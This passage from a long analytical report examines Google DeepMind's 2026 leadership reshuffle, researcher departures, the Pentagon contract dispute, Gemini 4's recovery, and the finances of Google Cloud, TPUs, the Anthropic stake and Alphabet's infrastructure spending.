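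The two sides are partly talking about different things. The engineers are right that Kavukcuoglu, who decides what goes into Gemini, works in California, but Google can still keep thousands of people in London. Most of the shift took place in 2025, when he moved and began reporting to Pichai for part of his work. The August change made the shift official and removed his remaining reporting line through Hassabis.

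### Who left Google in 2026

The reshuffle came after two months of departures.

| Who | Known for | When | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Silver | AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players | Early 2026 | Ineffable Intelligence, his own company |
| Noam Shazeer | The transformer; joint leader of Gemini | June | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis | June | Anthropic |
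| Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold | Shortly after Jumper | Anthropic |
| Alex Turner | Safety research | June | Resigned over the Pentagon contract |
| Jeff Dean | Google Brain; joint leader of Gemini | August | Discovery Loop |
| Oriol Vinyals | Joint leader of Gemini | August | Discovery Loop |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Google's computing infrastructure, built with Dean | August | Discovery Loop |
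| Quoc Le | Co-founding Google Brain | August | Discovery Loop |

Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his team from Character.AI less than two years before he left, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). With Dean and Vinyals also gone, Google had lost all three people whom Cai named as Gemini's joint leaders. The Next Web counted Kavukcuoglu as a fourth, and the only one still at the company. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both remaining technical leads quit on the day Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini 4.

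Google said the same-day announcements about Hassabis and Dean were unconnected. Dean's exit probably mattered less to Gemini than one might expect from his reputation. Albergotti reported that Dean had few direct reports and ran no major division, and The Information's Erin Woo had heard inside Google that he had become less central to Gemini.

#### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Dean told the New York Times that the founders might make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest, which would be harder inside a listed company such as Alphabet.

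Alphabet is a founding investor, and Google Cloud will supply computing power. Google therefore keeps a share of any profit and gains a customer, but it can no longer direct the founders' work. Shazeer and Jumper took their experience to direct competitors, so Google's models earn little or nothing from their new work. Dean's team may also compete with Google eventually, since a system that automates machine-learning research would be useful to any laboratory that bought it.

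#### The wider loss of staff

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported data from the British firm Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

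These ratios exaggerate the difference in how willing people are to stay, because a fast-growing company hires more people for each one it loses. Zeki put the annual growth of research and engineering staff at 27% for DeepMind and 152% for Anthropic. Suppose each had 100 such people and lost ten of them in a year:

- DeepMind would need 37 hires to grow by 27%, a ratio of 3.7
- Anthropic would need 162 hires to grow by 152%, a ratio of about 16.

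People would be leaving both at the same rate. The fall in DeepMind's own ratio is more informative, though slower hiring alone would also lower that ratio.

Zeki also found what it called a net loss in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text. People with this expertise made up 19.2% of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Their share of the staff may have shrunk while their number grew. In a head count, a new graduate counts the same as Noam Shazeer, so these figures cannot show how much experience DeepMind lost.

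DeepMind's position weakened more clearly in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where its share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Some of this decline was inevitable once other laboratories began hiring there, but it means European researchers who are unhappy at DeepMind can now move to another laboratory.

### Why people left

Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons: cash offers from rivals, valuable shares in labs about to go public, frustration at being behind, and exhaustion.

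The shares are probably the strongest attraction. Alphabet was worth about $4 trillion before its October fall, so its shares could double only if the company added another $4 trillion in value. A younger company can grow much faster in percentage terms, and a stock-market listing lets employees sell shares that were previously hard to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list in the summer of 2026, which also helps explain the timing of the departures. According to Zeki, they took 39% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous year. But Meta, which has been public since 2012, took another 21%, attracting them mostly with cash.

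Google offered some staff large retention bonuses and extra shares. To a researcher who is already rich, more money may matter much less than working at the leading laboratory. Three DeepMind engineers were frustrated enough about its neglect of coding to discuss it with a journalist. Sources inside the company told Axios that low morale had contributed to Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay. If so, the delay and the departures made each other worse.

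Exhaustion is harder to assess as a reason for leaving. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time in a race that never seemed to let up. Those conditions could make anyone want to leave, but they are a poor reason to join a rival in the same race.

Many of the longer-serving staff also disliked what DeepMind had become. A former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 had expected to work in a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In 2025 DeepMind introduced stricter internal reviews of papers and a six-month wait before publishing some of its work on generative AI. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects within a year, some of them to Gemini. Thirteen of the 29 authors Zeki counted on the main AlphaFold paper have now left.

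Google needed to move its best researchers onto Gemini to defend itself against ChatGPT, but some of them had joined DeepMind because it worked on other things. Newer labs have less of this problem because the people they hire know they are joining a company that sells models.

### The Pentagon contract and the union bid

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words", according to Nolan.

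The dispute had a long history. In 2018, after protests over a military contract called Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise from its published principles in February 2025, which angered many engineers. Staff had also objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021.

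Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June and said the Pentagon contract had prompted him to leave. He wrote that he had spent months arguing against it inside the company and had tried to win Dean's support. In May, a group of DeepMind's London staff had begun trying to unionize, which Nolan described as the first formal attempt at a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. In August the two sides still disagreed about which employees the union would represent. Google said it was negotiating in good faith.

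The contract clearly caused Turner's resignation, and Axios reported that several employees had publicly given it as their reason for leaving. It explains much less about the best-known departures. Shazeer went to OpenAI, which signed a similar contract. Anthropic refused to drop its own limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk, so researchers who objected to Google's contract had a reason to prefer Anthropic. But Nolan's sources attributed the exits in general to money, frustration and competition for position, and there is no good evidence that the contract was the deciding factor for Jumper, Adler or Pritzel. Most people who objected to the contract seem to have organized against it rather than left.

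### What studies of leadership changes have found

A leader's effect on an organisation is hard to measure because companies don't change leaders at random. They do it when something is going badly or a better candidate appears, and either could affect later results. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which a leader left for reasons unrelated to performance.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, linked Danish hospital records to the accounts of almost 13,000 companies, most of them small or medium-sized. It compared years in which a chief executive spent time in hospital with other years under the same executive. Comparing the same person at the same company avoids the problem that good companies may attract good managers. Profitability fell when the chief executive was in hospital. For long stays, the fall in annual operating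 profit was on the order of 1% of the company's assets, or about $100,000 for a company with $10 million in assets. The effect was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

DeepMind is a growing organisation that depends on skilled staff, so the study is a reason to think its leadership matters. But an executive's illness leaves an unplanned gap, whereas Kavukcuoglu took over on the same day and already knew the work. Google also has far more managers who could step in than Danish companies of that size.

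Hassabis had the title of chief executive, but evidence from Semafor, Reuters and The Information suggests that Kavukcuoglu was doing much of that job on Gemini. If so, Kavukcuoglu, who stayed, was the person whose absence would have hurt Gemini most in 2026.

For the researchers who left, *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, offers a better comparison. It compared the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with similar collaborators of eminent scientists who had not died. After a scientist's death, collaborators' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The loss was concentrated among collaborators who worked on similar ideas to the scientist's, and depended less on whether they worked in the same place. This suggests that they had mainly lost a source of ideas.

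A loss of that size would be small for a large laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the people who left had 200 close collaborators in a group of 2,000, and that each of the 200 now produced 8% less. The group's output would fall by:

200 × 8% ÷ 2,000 = 0.8%

This leaves out the work of the people who left, and it treats a model as if it were a set of separate papers. Hundreds of people contribute to one training run, and a single decision about it can affect everyone's work, so losing a technical lead could do far more damage than the average loss in the study. A move to Anthropic is also worse for Google than a death in one respect, because the scientist starts helping a competitor.

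Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later studied 452 stars in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After a star died, former collaborators published much less in the star's area, but researchers who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Newcomers had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still active. The departures at Google could similarly make room for people with different priorities, such as coding agents. In academia, though, that process took years, which is too slow to explain anything that happened between August and November.

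### How much credit the new management deserves for Gemini 4

Google was already training Gemini 4 when Kavukcuoglu took charge, and Hassabis praised the model in his farewell memo. Because Kavukcuoglu held a position there throughout the period, it is difficult to compare Google DeepMind before and after the change of leadership.

| Period | What happened to Gemini | Kavukcuoglu's position |
|---|---|---|
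| Summer 2025 | Google gave coding too little priority, according to one of its engineers | Technology chief and chief AI architect |
| November 2025 | Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which tied for first place by the end of the year | The same |
| April to May 2026 | Google made the investments that Kavukcuoglu credits for the recovery | The same |
| June to July 2026 | Google missed its dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro | The same |
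| By early August 2026 | Training of Gemini 4 was under way | The same |
| 30 September to 18 November 2026 | Google released four Gemini 4 models | Head of Google DeepMind |

The dates in the third row come from Kavukcuoglu. He said in late November that the recovery had not happened overnight and that Google had made the right bets six or seven months earlier, 财联社 reported, which was at least two months before his promotion. He was already running much of Gemini in the spring, so he gets the credit whether the recovery began then or when he was promoted, and the remark is less modest than it seems. By the same reasoning, he shares responsibility for the missed deadlines, and for the neglect of coding if the engineer's account is right. So does Hassabis, who was in charge of both of them.

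In eight weeks, a new head could decide when to stop training, which versions to release, and whether to keep assigning chips and staff to Gemini 3.5 Pro. The faster pace of releases is probably the clearest sign of a change in management. The quality of the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, depended more on decisions made before August. The new head had more time to influence Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, which came out 12 and 15 weeks after the reshuffle, although they belong to the same family as Argon.

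Some recovery was likely under any manager. Companies tend to change leaders at a low point, which usually results from both lasting problems and bad luck, and the bad luck tends to pass. Google's August rank was also based on a small Flash model, so almost any competent large model would have raised it.

Kavukcuoglu offered a different explanation, telling the Financial Times that the latest jump in ability came from self-improvement, according to Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng*. He meant that AI systems did part of the work of improving AI systems. This could well have made Google faster, but Hassabis had said in May that all the leading laboratories were focusing on it (Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026)). Self-improvement therefore does not explain why Google gained on its rivals, unless Google started using it later or used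 it better.

In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its chance of returning to the state of the art had fallen to zero. The recovery has proved that forecast wrong. Gemini researchers, who kept copies of the article at their desks, have since asked for a retraction. Google finished a first-rate model after losing three of Gemini's leaders, but those leaders had helped to start it. The first fair test of whether Google can start the next one just as well without them will be a model that it planned after August.

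### Research autonomy and safety decisions

In 2021, Google ended DeepMind's attempt to win legal independence, so Hassabis's title gave him no power to defy Pichai. But under him the laboratory had a leader with his own public standing, a Nobel Prize and a long record of talking about the dangers of AI. Some DeepMind employees told Axios that replacing a chief executive with a senior vice president reduced the laboratory's influence inside Google.

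Having a separate chief executive had done little to protect DeepMind in the previous two years. Hassabis was in charge when DeepMind tightened its publication rules, when Google dropped its promise about weapons, and when it signed the Pentagon contract. He was also in charge in the spring of 2025, when Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. An AI governance expert called the report "meager", and in August 2025 British lawmakers accused the laboratory of a "breach of trust" over the delay (Fortune's *Google DeepMind* news page). These are only the cases that became public, and outsiders could not know if Hassabis ever stopped a worse contract or an unsafe release in private.

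The new structure could affect safety by putting more pressure on one person. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for delivering Gemini on time and getting it into Google's products. If safety tests turn up a problem the week before a launch, he has strong reasons to go ahead, and he reports to Pichai, who has to explain delays to investors. Hassabis faced similar pressure but had less to do with product schedules. It matters whether Hassabis can still delay a release as chairman. Alphabet's spokesperson told Cai that his duties were research, strategy and a small staff, and mentioned no power to delay releases.

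Hassabis may contribute more to safety now that he isn't responsible for shipping products. In May, while still chief executive, he told Axios that safety work "needs to be accelerated" and that he was discussing possible measures with the heads of other laboratories. As chairman, he can continue those talks with more time and without negotiating as the head of a competing laboratory. But other companies may take him less seriously if they know someone else decides what Google releases.

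There is little evidence so far that safety decisions have become better or worse. Releasing Gemini 4 Carbon early to cybersecurity defenders was a real precaution, but Google gave up little by taking it. Kavukcuoglu has said that Google will keep human oversight of self-improving systems because of the danger of losing control of them. A harder test would be whether Google holds back a model that is ready to sell and ahead of its rivals but not yet safe enough to release.

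## Google Cloud, TPU chips and the cost of the build-out

Google Cloud rents out computing power and sells AI models and office software to organisations. The replacement effect hardly applies here, because a bank that pays for Gemini in its call centre is not replacing searches on which Google would have sold ads. Cloud revenue doubled in the year to September 2026. But Google needs far more data centres and chips to supply these customers, its search engine and its laboratory, and Alphabet is now spending more on this infrastructure than its businesses bring in.

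### What Google Cloud sells

Google Cloud sells three main things to AI customers:

- **Computing power.** Customers run their own software on chips in Google's data centres and pay for what they use.
- **Access to Gemini.** Customers send requests to the model and pay by the token, or subscribe to Gemini Enterprise, which they can use to build and run agents.
- **Business software.** Companies subscribe to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Docs and Meet and has Gemini built in.

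Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors that customers who build agents also buy computing power to run them and storage for the agents' memory (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). He said that about 75 customers had each used at least 10 trillion tokens on Gemini Enterprise in the past year. Ten trillion input tokens would cost $30 million at Gemini 4 Neon's standard price.

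In the second quarter of 2026 Google also began selling complete TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centres. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for that quarter reported a limited number of these agreements and said most of the revenue would come in 2027.

Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia chips and offers other companies' models, including Claude. Kurian told Fortune (2025) that large companies want this choice and that 95% of them use more than one cloud provider. Selling rivals' products has protected the business from Gemini's troubles. Cloud revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter of 2026. It grew by 103% in the third, although Google had no up-to-date large model to sell until it released Gemini 4 Argon on the last day of that quarter. Cloud growth is therefore a poor measure of how well Google competes on models.

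### How TPUs lower the cost of computing

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. A general-purpose processor keeps fetching numbers from memory and writing results back, which can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. A TPU passes the numbers through a grid of thousands of small multipliers, so it uses each number many times before going back to memory. This design makes the chip very efficient at this kind of multiplication but less flexible.

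Google's engineers reported in 2017 that the first TPU ran trained models 15 to 30 times as fast as Intel and Nvidia chips of its day. In 2023 they reported that the fourth generation was only 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100, while the A100 used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. By then Nvidia had added circuits for the same kind of arithmetic and was selling a successor to the A100.

Price is now probably the larger advantage. Nvidia has recently kept about three-quarters of its revenue after manufacturing costs, so a chip that sells for $40,000 may cost about $10,000 to make. Google avoids most of that markup, although it pays its own designers, the manufacturer and Broadcom, the chip company that helps it develop TPUs. Much of the design cost is the same however many chips Google makes, so selling TPUs to outsiders spreads that cost over more chips.

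The percentage saving on a whole data centre is smaller than the saving on chips. About 60% of the value of Alphabet's technical infrastructure is in servers and network equipment, and most of the rest is in land and buildings, which cost much the same whichever chips are used. Suppose an Nvidia installation costs $100 million, of which $60 million is equipment. If TPUs made the equipment 40% cheaper, the total would fall to $76 million, a saving of 24%.

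In November 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the full cost of owning and running the TPU of that time was roughly 40% lower than that of a comparable Nvidia system for Google itself, and roughly 30% lower for an outside customer. The estimate rests on assumptions about prices that neither Google nor Nvidia publishes, and both have since introduced newer chips. In April 2026 Google announced separate TPUs for training models and for running them, according to Capacity's *New Google Cloud TPUs could be ‘connective tissue’ for agentic AI* (2026).

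Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has questioned Google's performance claims for its TPUs and said that Google has not submitted the chips to independent tests. Kurian replied that many AI laboratories use them, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. That is some evidence in the chips' favor, because a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on computing will compare costs carefully. Kurian counts more than 100 significant TPU customers. But some of them may have chosen TPUs because they could not get enough Nvidia chips, and the best-known customer, Anthropic, has received money from Google.

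Other cloud companies are pursuing the same savings. Amazon has its own AI chip, Trainium, and Microsoft is developing chips too. Kurian says Google's TPU business is more than twice the size of the next-largest cloud company's chip business (IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*). The newer labs can also rent TPUs, so Google's cost advantage over Anthropic is smaller than its advantage over a company that has to buy from Nvidia.

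### Cloud's share of Alphabet's profit

Cloud's operating profit tripled in a year, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue | Cloud operating profit | Cloud margin | Alphabet operating profit | Cloud's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $15.2bn | $3.6bn | 24% | $31.2bn | 12% |
| First, 2026 | $20.0bn | $6.6bn | 33% | $39.7bn | 17% |
| Second, 2026 | $24.8bn | $8.8bn | 36% | $40.8bn | 22% |
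| Third, 2026 | $30.7bn | $11.1bn | 36% | $40.6bn | 27% |

Advertising still earns much more than Cloud. Alphabet reports advertising within Google Services, which also includes subscriptions, phones and the Play app store. Google Services made an operating profit of $39.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than four times Cloud's. If Alphabet's other activities lost about as much in the third quarter as in the second, Google Services made roughly $37 billion, more than three times Cloud's profit.

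Some of Cloud's growth is less repeatable than the rest. When Google rents out a TPU system, it records the revenue over the life of the contract, but when it sells one, it records most of the revenue on delivery. Kurian called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth and said growth was also very strong without them, but gave no figure. Google also bought the security company Wiz for $29.5 billion in March, and Wiz's revenue now counts towards Cloud's, but it cannot explain much of the increase. Even if Wiz's annual revenue were a tenth of its purchase price, it would add only about $0.7 billion to a quarter in which Cloud revenue rose by $15.5 billion.

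Cloud's profit also excludes the cost of developing Gemini. Alphabet reports its shared AI research, including the computing power used to develop its general models, separately under Alphabet-level activities. That category lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter, up from $3.4 billion a year earlier. If Alphabet had charged half of the $5.8 billion to Cloud, Cloud's margin that quarter would have fallen from 36% to 24%. The accounting is reasonable because Search uses the same models, but it makes selling Gemini look more profitable than it would be for a company that sold only a model.

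### Google as Anthropic's supplier and shareholder

In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs, in an agreement worth tens of billions of dollars. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. In its IPO filing, Anthropic projects that Google will own 13.7% of the company after the IPO and Amazon 14.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Google's and Amazon's shares will generally carry no votes, so Google has little influence over what Anthropic builds or where it buys computing power.

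Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026)), so a 13.7% stake would be worth about $132 billion. Alphabet's accounts are consistent with a stake of about that size. At the end of June, it valued one large group of its holdings in private companies at $124.3 billion, most of which it attributed to a single unnamed company, almost certainly Anthropic.

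Google may also invest more in Anthropic. Exhibits to Anthropic's IPO filing allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Alphabet separately reported that it had committed $20 billion to an unnamed private company, payable if that company meets operational and financial milestones by 2030. The two may be parts of the same arrangement, but the filings do not confirm this.

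#### How much of the backlog depends on Anthropic

Backlog is the value of work that customers have contracted for and Google has not yet delivered. It has grown very quickly:

| Date | Backlog |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $155bn |
| March 2026 | More than $460bn |
| June 2026 | $514bn |
| September 2026 | $568bn |

(The first three figures are for Cloud alone. The last is for all of Alphabet, but Cloud made up 99% of the total in June.)

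Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) said Google Cloud's backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter. Alphabet began counting contracts of a year or less that quarter, but an increase of more than $200 billion must have come mainly from a few very large contracts.

Alphabet does not report Anthropic's share of the backlog. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic's filing shows that it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft a combined total of at least $269 billion for computing. Google's part of that total would determine how much of the backlog depends on Anthropic.

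| Google's part of the $269 billion | Amount | Share of September's backlog |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $67bn | 12% |
| Half | $135bn | 24% |
| Three-quarters | $202bn | 36% |

The true share could be higher, since $269 billion is a minimum. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing in all. Anthropic can pay only if its revenue keeps growing fast or investors and lenders keep financing it. Broadcom is already lending it money for chips through $42 billion of notes, with 9% interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

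Google also holds a minority stake in another customer, Crux AI, a joint venture that offers TPU systems. The backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, Rijo reported. When a supplier finances its customers, some of its reported demand depends on its own money. The customers may still have real uses for the chips, but their orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from companies that Google did not help finance.

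#### A hedge or help for a rival

Google's stake and supply contracts reduce its losses if customers prefer Claude to Gemini. Suppose a company is deciding which model to spend $100 on:

- If it buys Gemini through Google Cloud, Google makes $36 at Cloud's current margin.
- If it buys Claude directly, and Anthropic spends $50 of the money on computing, half of it at Google, Google makes $9 on that $25. If Anthropic also makes a profit of $20, Google's 13.7% share of it is worth $2.70.

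Google therefore recovers nearly $12, about a third of what it would have made from Gemini. It would get more if the customer bought Claude through Google Cloud. (The $50 and $20 are invented figures.)

Google would gain financially from refusing to supply Anthropic only if the refusal kept more than a third of such customers with Gemini. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic can also rent from Amazon and Microsoft. The same reasoning can justify AI Mode.

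But chips are scarce, and Amazon and Microsoft could not quickly replace everything Anthropic gets from Google. Google's supply lets Anthropic train larger models or train them sooner. Anthropic has already retaken first place on the Intelligence Index from Google, and better models also help it recruit from DeepMind. The calculation for a single sale leaves out these longer-term effects.

The hedge also protects Google only if it loses customers to Anthropic. If OpenAI won them instead, Google would gain much less. If demand for AI fell everywhere, the stake and the contracts would add to Google's losses, because its Anthropic shares would lose value just as Anthropic was struggling to pay for its computing, and Google would have more data-centre capacity than it needed. Alphabet warns investors that a large customer's failure to pay could leave the company with capacity it cannot easily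 repurpose.

Supplying Anthropic with chips looks sensible for Alphabet's shareholders, who profit from both companies. It is worse for Google DeepMind, whose competitor gets similar chips without having to design them.

### Dividing chips between customers and DeepMind

Google does not publish how it divides its chips. The division matters because even DeepMind's own models were competing with each other for chips in the summer of 2026. Kavukcuoglu, who helps settle competing demands for the chips, and Kurian both report to Pichai.

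Google's accounts make renting chips to customers look better in the short run than using them to train Gemini. A chip rented to Anthropic brings in revenue the same quarter, while one that trains Gemini adds to costs at once and may not earn anything for a year. Christensen's theory predicts that managers under pressure for quarterly profits will favour the paying customer, especially now that Cloud is Alphabet's fastest-growing source of profit.

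Alphabet's costs are a rough sign that DeepMind has not lost out to Cloud customers. In the second quarter of 2026, the loss from Alphabet-level activities, mainly shared AI research, rose 72% from a year earlier, while Cloud's costs other than staff pay rose 71%. Both figures include much besides chips, so the match is partly a coincidence, but research spending is growing about as fast as spending on customers.

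Selling TPU systems is a stronger commitment than renting them out, because Google can use rented chips to train Gemini once the contract ends but cannot do this with a system in a customer's building. Alphabet's inventory, which consists mainly of TPU hardware for sale and devices such as phones, rose from $2.4 billion to $10 billion in the first half of 2026. Some of those chips could presumably have gone into Google's own data centres.

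More money cannot solve the shortage immediately. In the first quarter of 2026 Alphabet spent slightly less than analysts had expected because of the timing of chip deliveries and data-centre construction, according to S&P Global (2026). At the end of June it had $122.8 billion of assets not yet in use, mostly data centres under construction and equipment awaiting installation.

### How Alphabet is paying for the build-out

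Capital expenditure reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the $24 billion of a year earlier.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $45.8bn | $35.7bn | $10.1bn |
| Second | $39.1bn | $44.9bn | −$5.9bn |
| Third | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |

(Some figures are calculated from other reported totals, and rounding accounts for small differences.)

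In July Alphabet raised its full-year capital expenditure forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*. Alphabet confirmed the new forecast in October. It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so the forecast implies $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If cash from operations stayed at $42 billion, free cash flow for the quarter would be about −$21 billion to −$31 billion.

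Gerut reported that analysts and investors could expect Alphabet's spending to rise to $300 billion in 2027, but did not attribute that number to the company, so it is better treated as a forecast than as company guidance. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, put off giving further details until the fourth-quarter results.

#### The share sale in June

Gerut put the amount of equity that Alphabet raised in June at $84.8 billion, but Alphabet had received only $49.6 billion by the end of that month:

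- $20.5 billion from selling ordinary shares to the public
- $10 billion from selling ordinary shares to Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company
- $19 billion from preferred shares, which pay a dividend of 6.25% a year and convert into ordinary shares in 2029.

The larger total appears to include a separate programme under which Alphabet may sell up to $40 billion of shares on the market over time. Alphabet had sold none by 30 June, and it intends to use the proceeds mainly for the taxes due when employees receive their shares.

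The sale reversed a long-standing policy. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Its long-term debt also doubled in six months to $98.2 billion. Some of its sterling bonds are not due until 2126.

Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, although $80 billion of that was in SpaceX shares it could not yet freely sell. Capital expenditure exceeded cash from operations by only about $5 billion over the first nine months of 2026, far less than the share sale raised. Alphabet also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and other intangible assets in the first half of the year, and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies. Most of the money from the share sale is therefore available for future spending.

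Much of that spending is hard to cancel. By September Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Rijo. It had also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment. It would have to pay only if those companies defaulted, which is most likely in a slump.

### Why slower search growth matters more now

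Search brings in cash that Google can spend on data centres. If search revenue started at $250 billion a year, close to its current level, it would reach about $342 billion after two years of 17% growth, or $314 billion after two years of 12% growth. If Google kept 60% of the difference after payments to partners, other costs and tax, the slower growth would leave it with $17 billion less cash in the second year.

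When free cash flow was strongly positive, Alphabet could have covered that gap by buying back fewer shares. It has since stopped buybacks, so it would now have to borrow, sell more shares, use its reserves or build less. Interest on an extra $17 billion of debt at 5% would be less than $1 billion a year, which Alphabet could easily afford. The larger problem is that slower growth in Search could last for many years while the spending commitments remain.

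A lower share price also makes it more expensive for Alphabet to raise money by selling shares. After the 12.6% fall on 29 October, it would have to issue about 14% more shares to raise the same amount, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Investors' worries about Search can therefore raise the cost of the build-out, even if demand for cloud services remains strong.

Building less would protect Google's cash flow, but the company might have to train fewer models, run cheaper ones in Search, or turn away cloud customers who would then go to Amazon or Microsoft. Google can protect Search and compete on models at the same time while it has cash to spare, but when cash is short, spending on one more obviously limits spending on the other.

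### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

Analysts disagreed about whether Cloud's success made up for the weaker search results. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives told clients, "This is the Cloud print we have been waiting for," and said it mattered more than the Search figure. Luke Lango, who blamed the fall in the shares on Alphabet's financing, also thought demand was strong. Melissa Otto of S&P Global noted that Cloud's margin had widened to 36.2%, although investors had feared that it had peaked in the previous quarter.

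The backlog supports this view. In June Alphabet expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years. That would be about $130 billion a year before any new contracts, slightly more than Cloud's current annual rate of revenue. But a substantial part of the backlog may depend on Anthropic.

David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors was more pessimistic. He agreed that Cloud had done what it was supposed to, but wrote that "The problem is everything else." Alphabet's profits partly support his view. Operating profit rose by 30% in the third quarter, but the year-earlier figure included a $3.5 billion charge for a European fine, and the latest one included about $1 billion for two others. Without those charges, operating profit rose by about $6.9 billion. Cloud's profit rose by $7.5 billion, so the combined result of everything else was slightly worse than a year before. Higher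 spending on AI research explains at least some of that, so the figures do not show that advertising became less profitable.

Cloud's margin will also come under pressure. Kataria (2026) noted that Alphabet's overall margin had already fallen short of forecasts in the second quarter as spending accelerated. Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on long-lived assets in the first half of the year but recorded only $13.6 billion of depreciation, the part of such assets' cost that it charges against profit each year. If it spends $200 billion in 2026, with 60% going to servers and network equipment that it uses for six years, that equipment alone will add $20 billion a year to its costs. Cloud can absorb its share if customers pay for the new capacity as soon as it opens. If they don't, Google will need the profits from Search to cover the costs.

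## The Gemini app, Android, Chrome and the agreement with Apple

On 11 August 2026, six days after the leadership change at Google DeepMind, Pichai announced that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users. Gemini 3.5 Pro was still unreleased, and several rivals had better models. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* called Google's audience its main asset while its technology lagged. Google reaches that audience through distribution, the channels that put a product in front of users. If owning those channels is enough to win users, Google can withstand an occasional bad year in model development.

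### Google's channels

| Channel | How people come across Gemini | Who sets the default |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | They open it on a phone or visit its website | The user |
| Android | It comes with most new phones and often opens from the power button | Google and the phone maker |
| Chrome | A button opens Gemini beside a web page, and the address bar leads to Google Search | Google |
| Workspace | It drafts and summarises inside Gmail, Docs and Meet | Google and the customer's IT department |
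| Apple devices | A Gemini-based model works inside Siri, under Apple's name | Apple |

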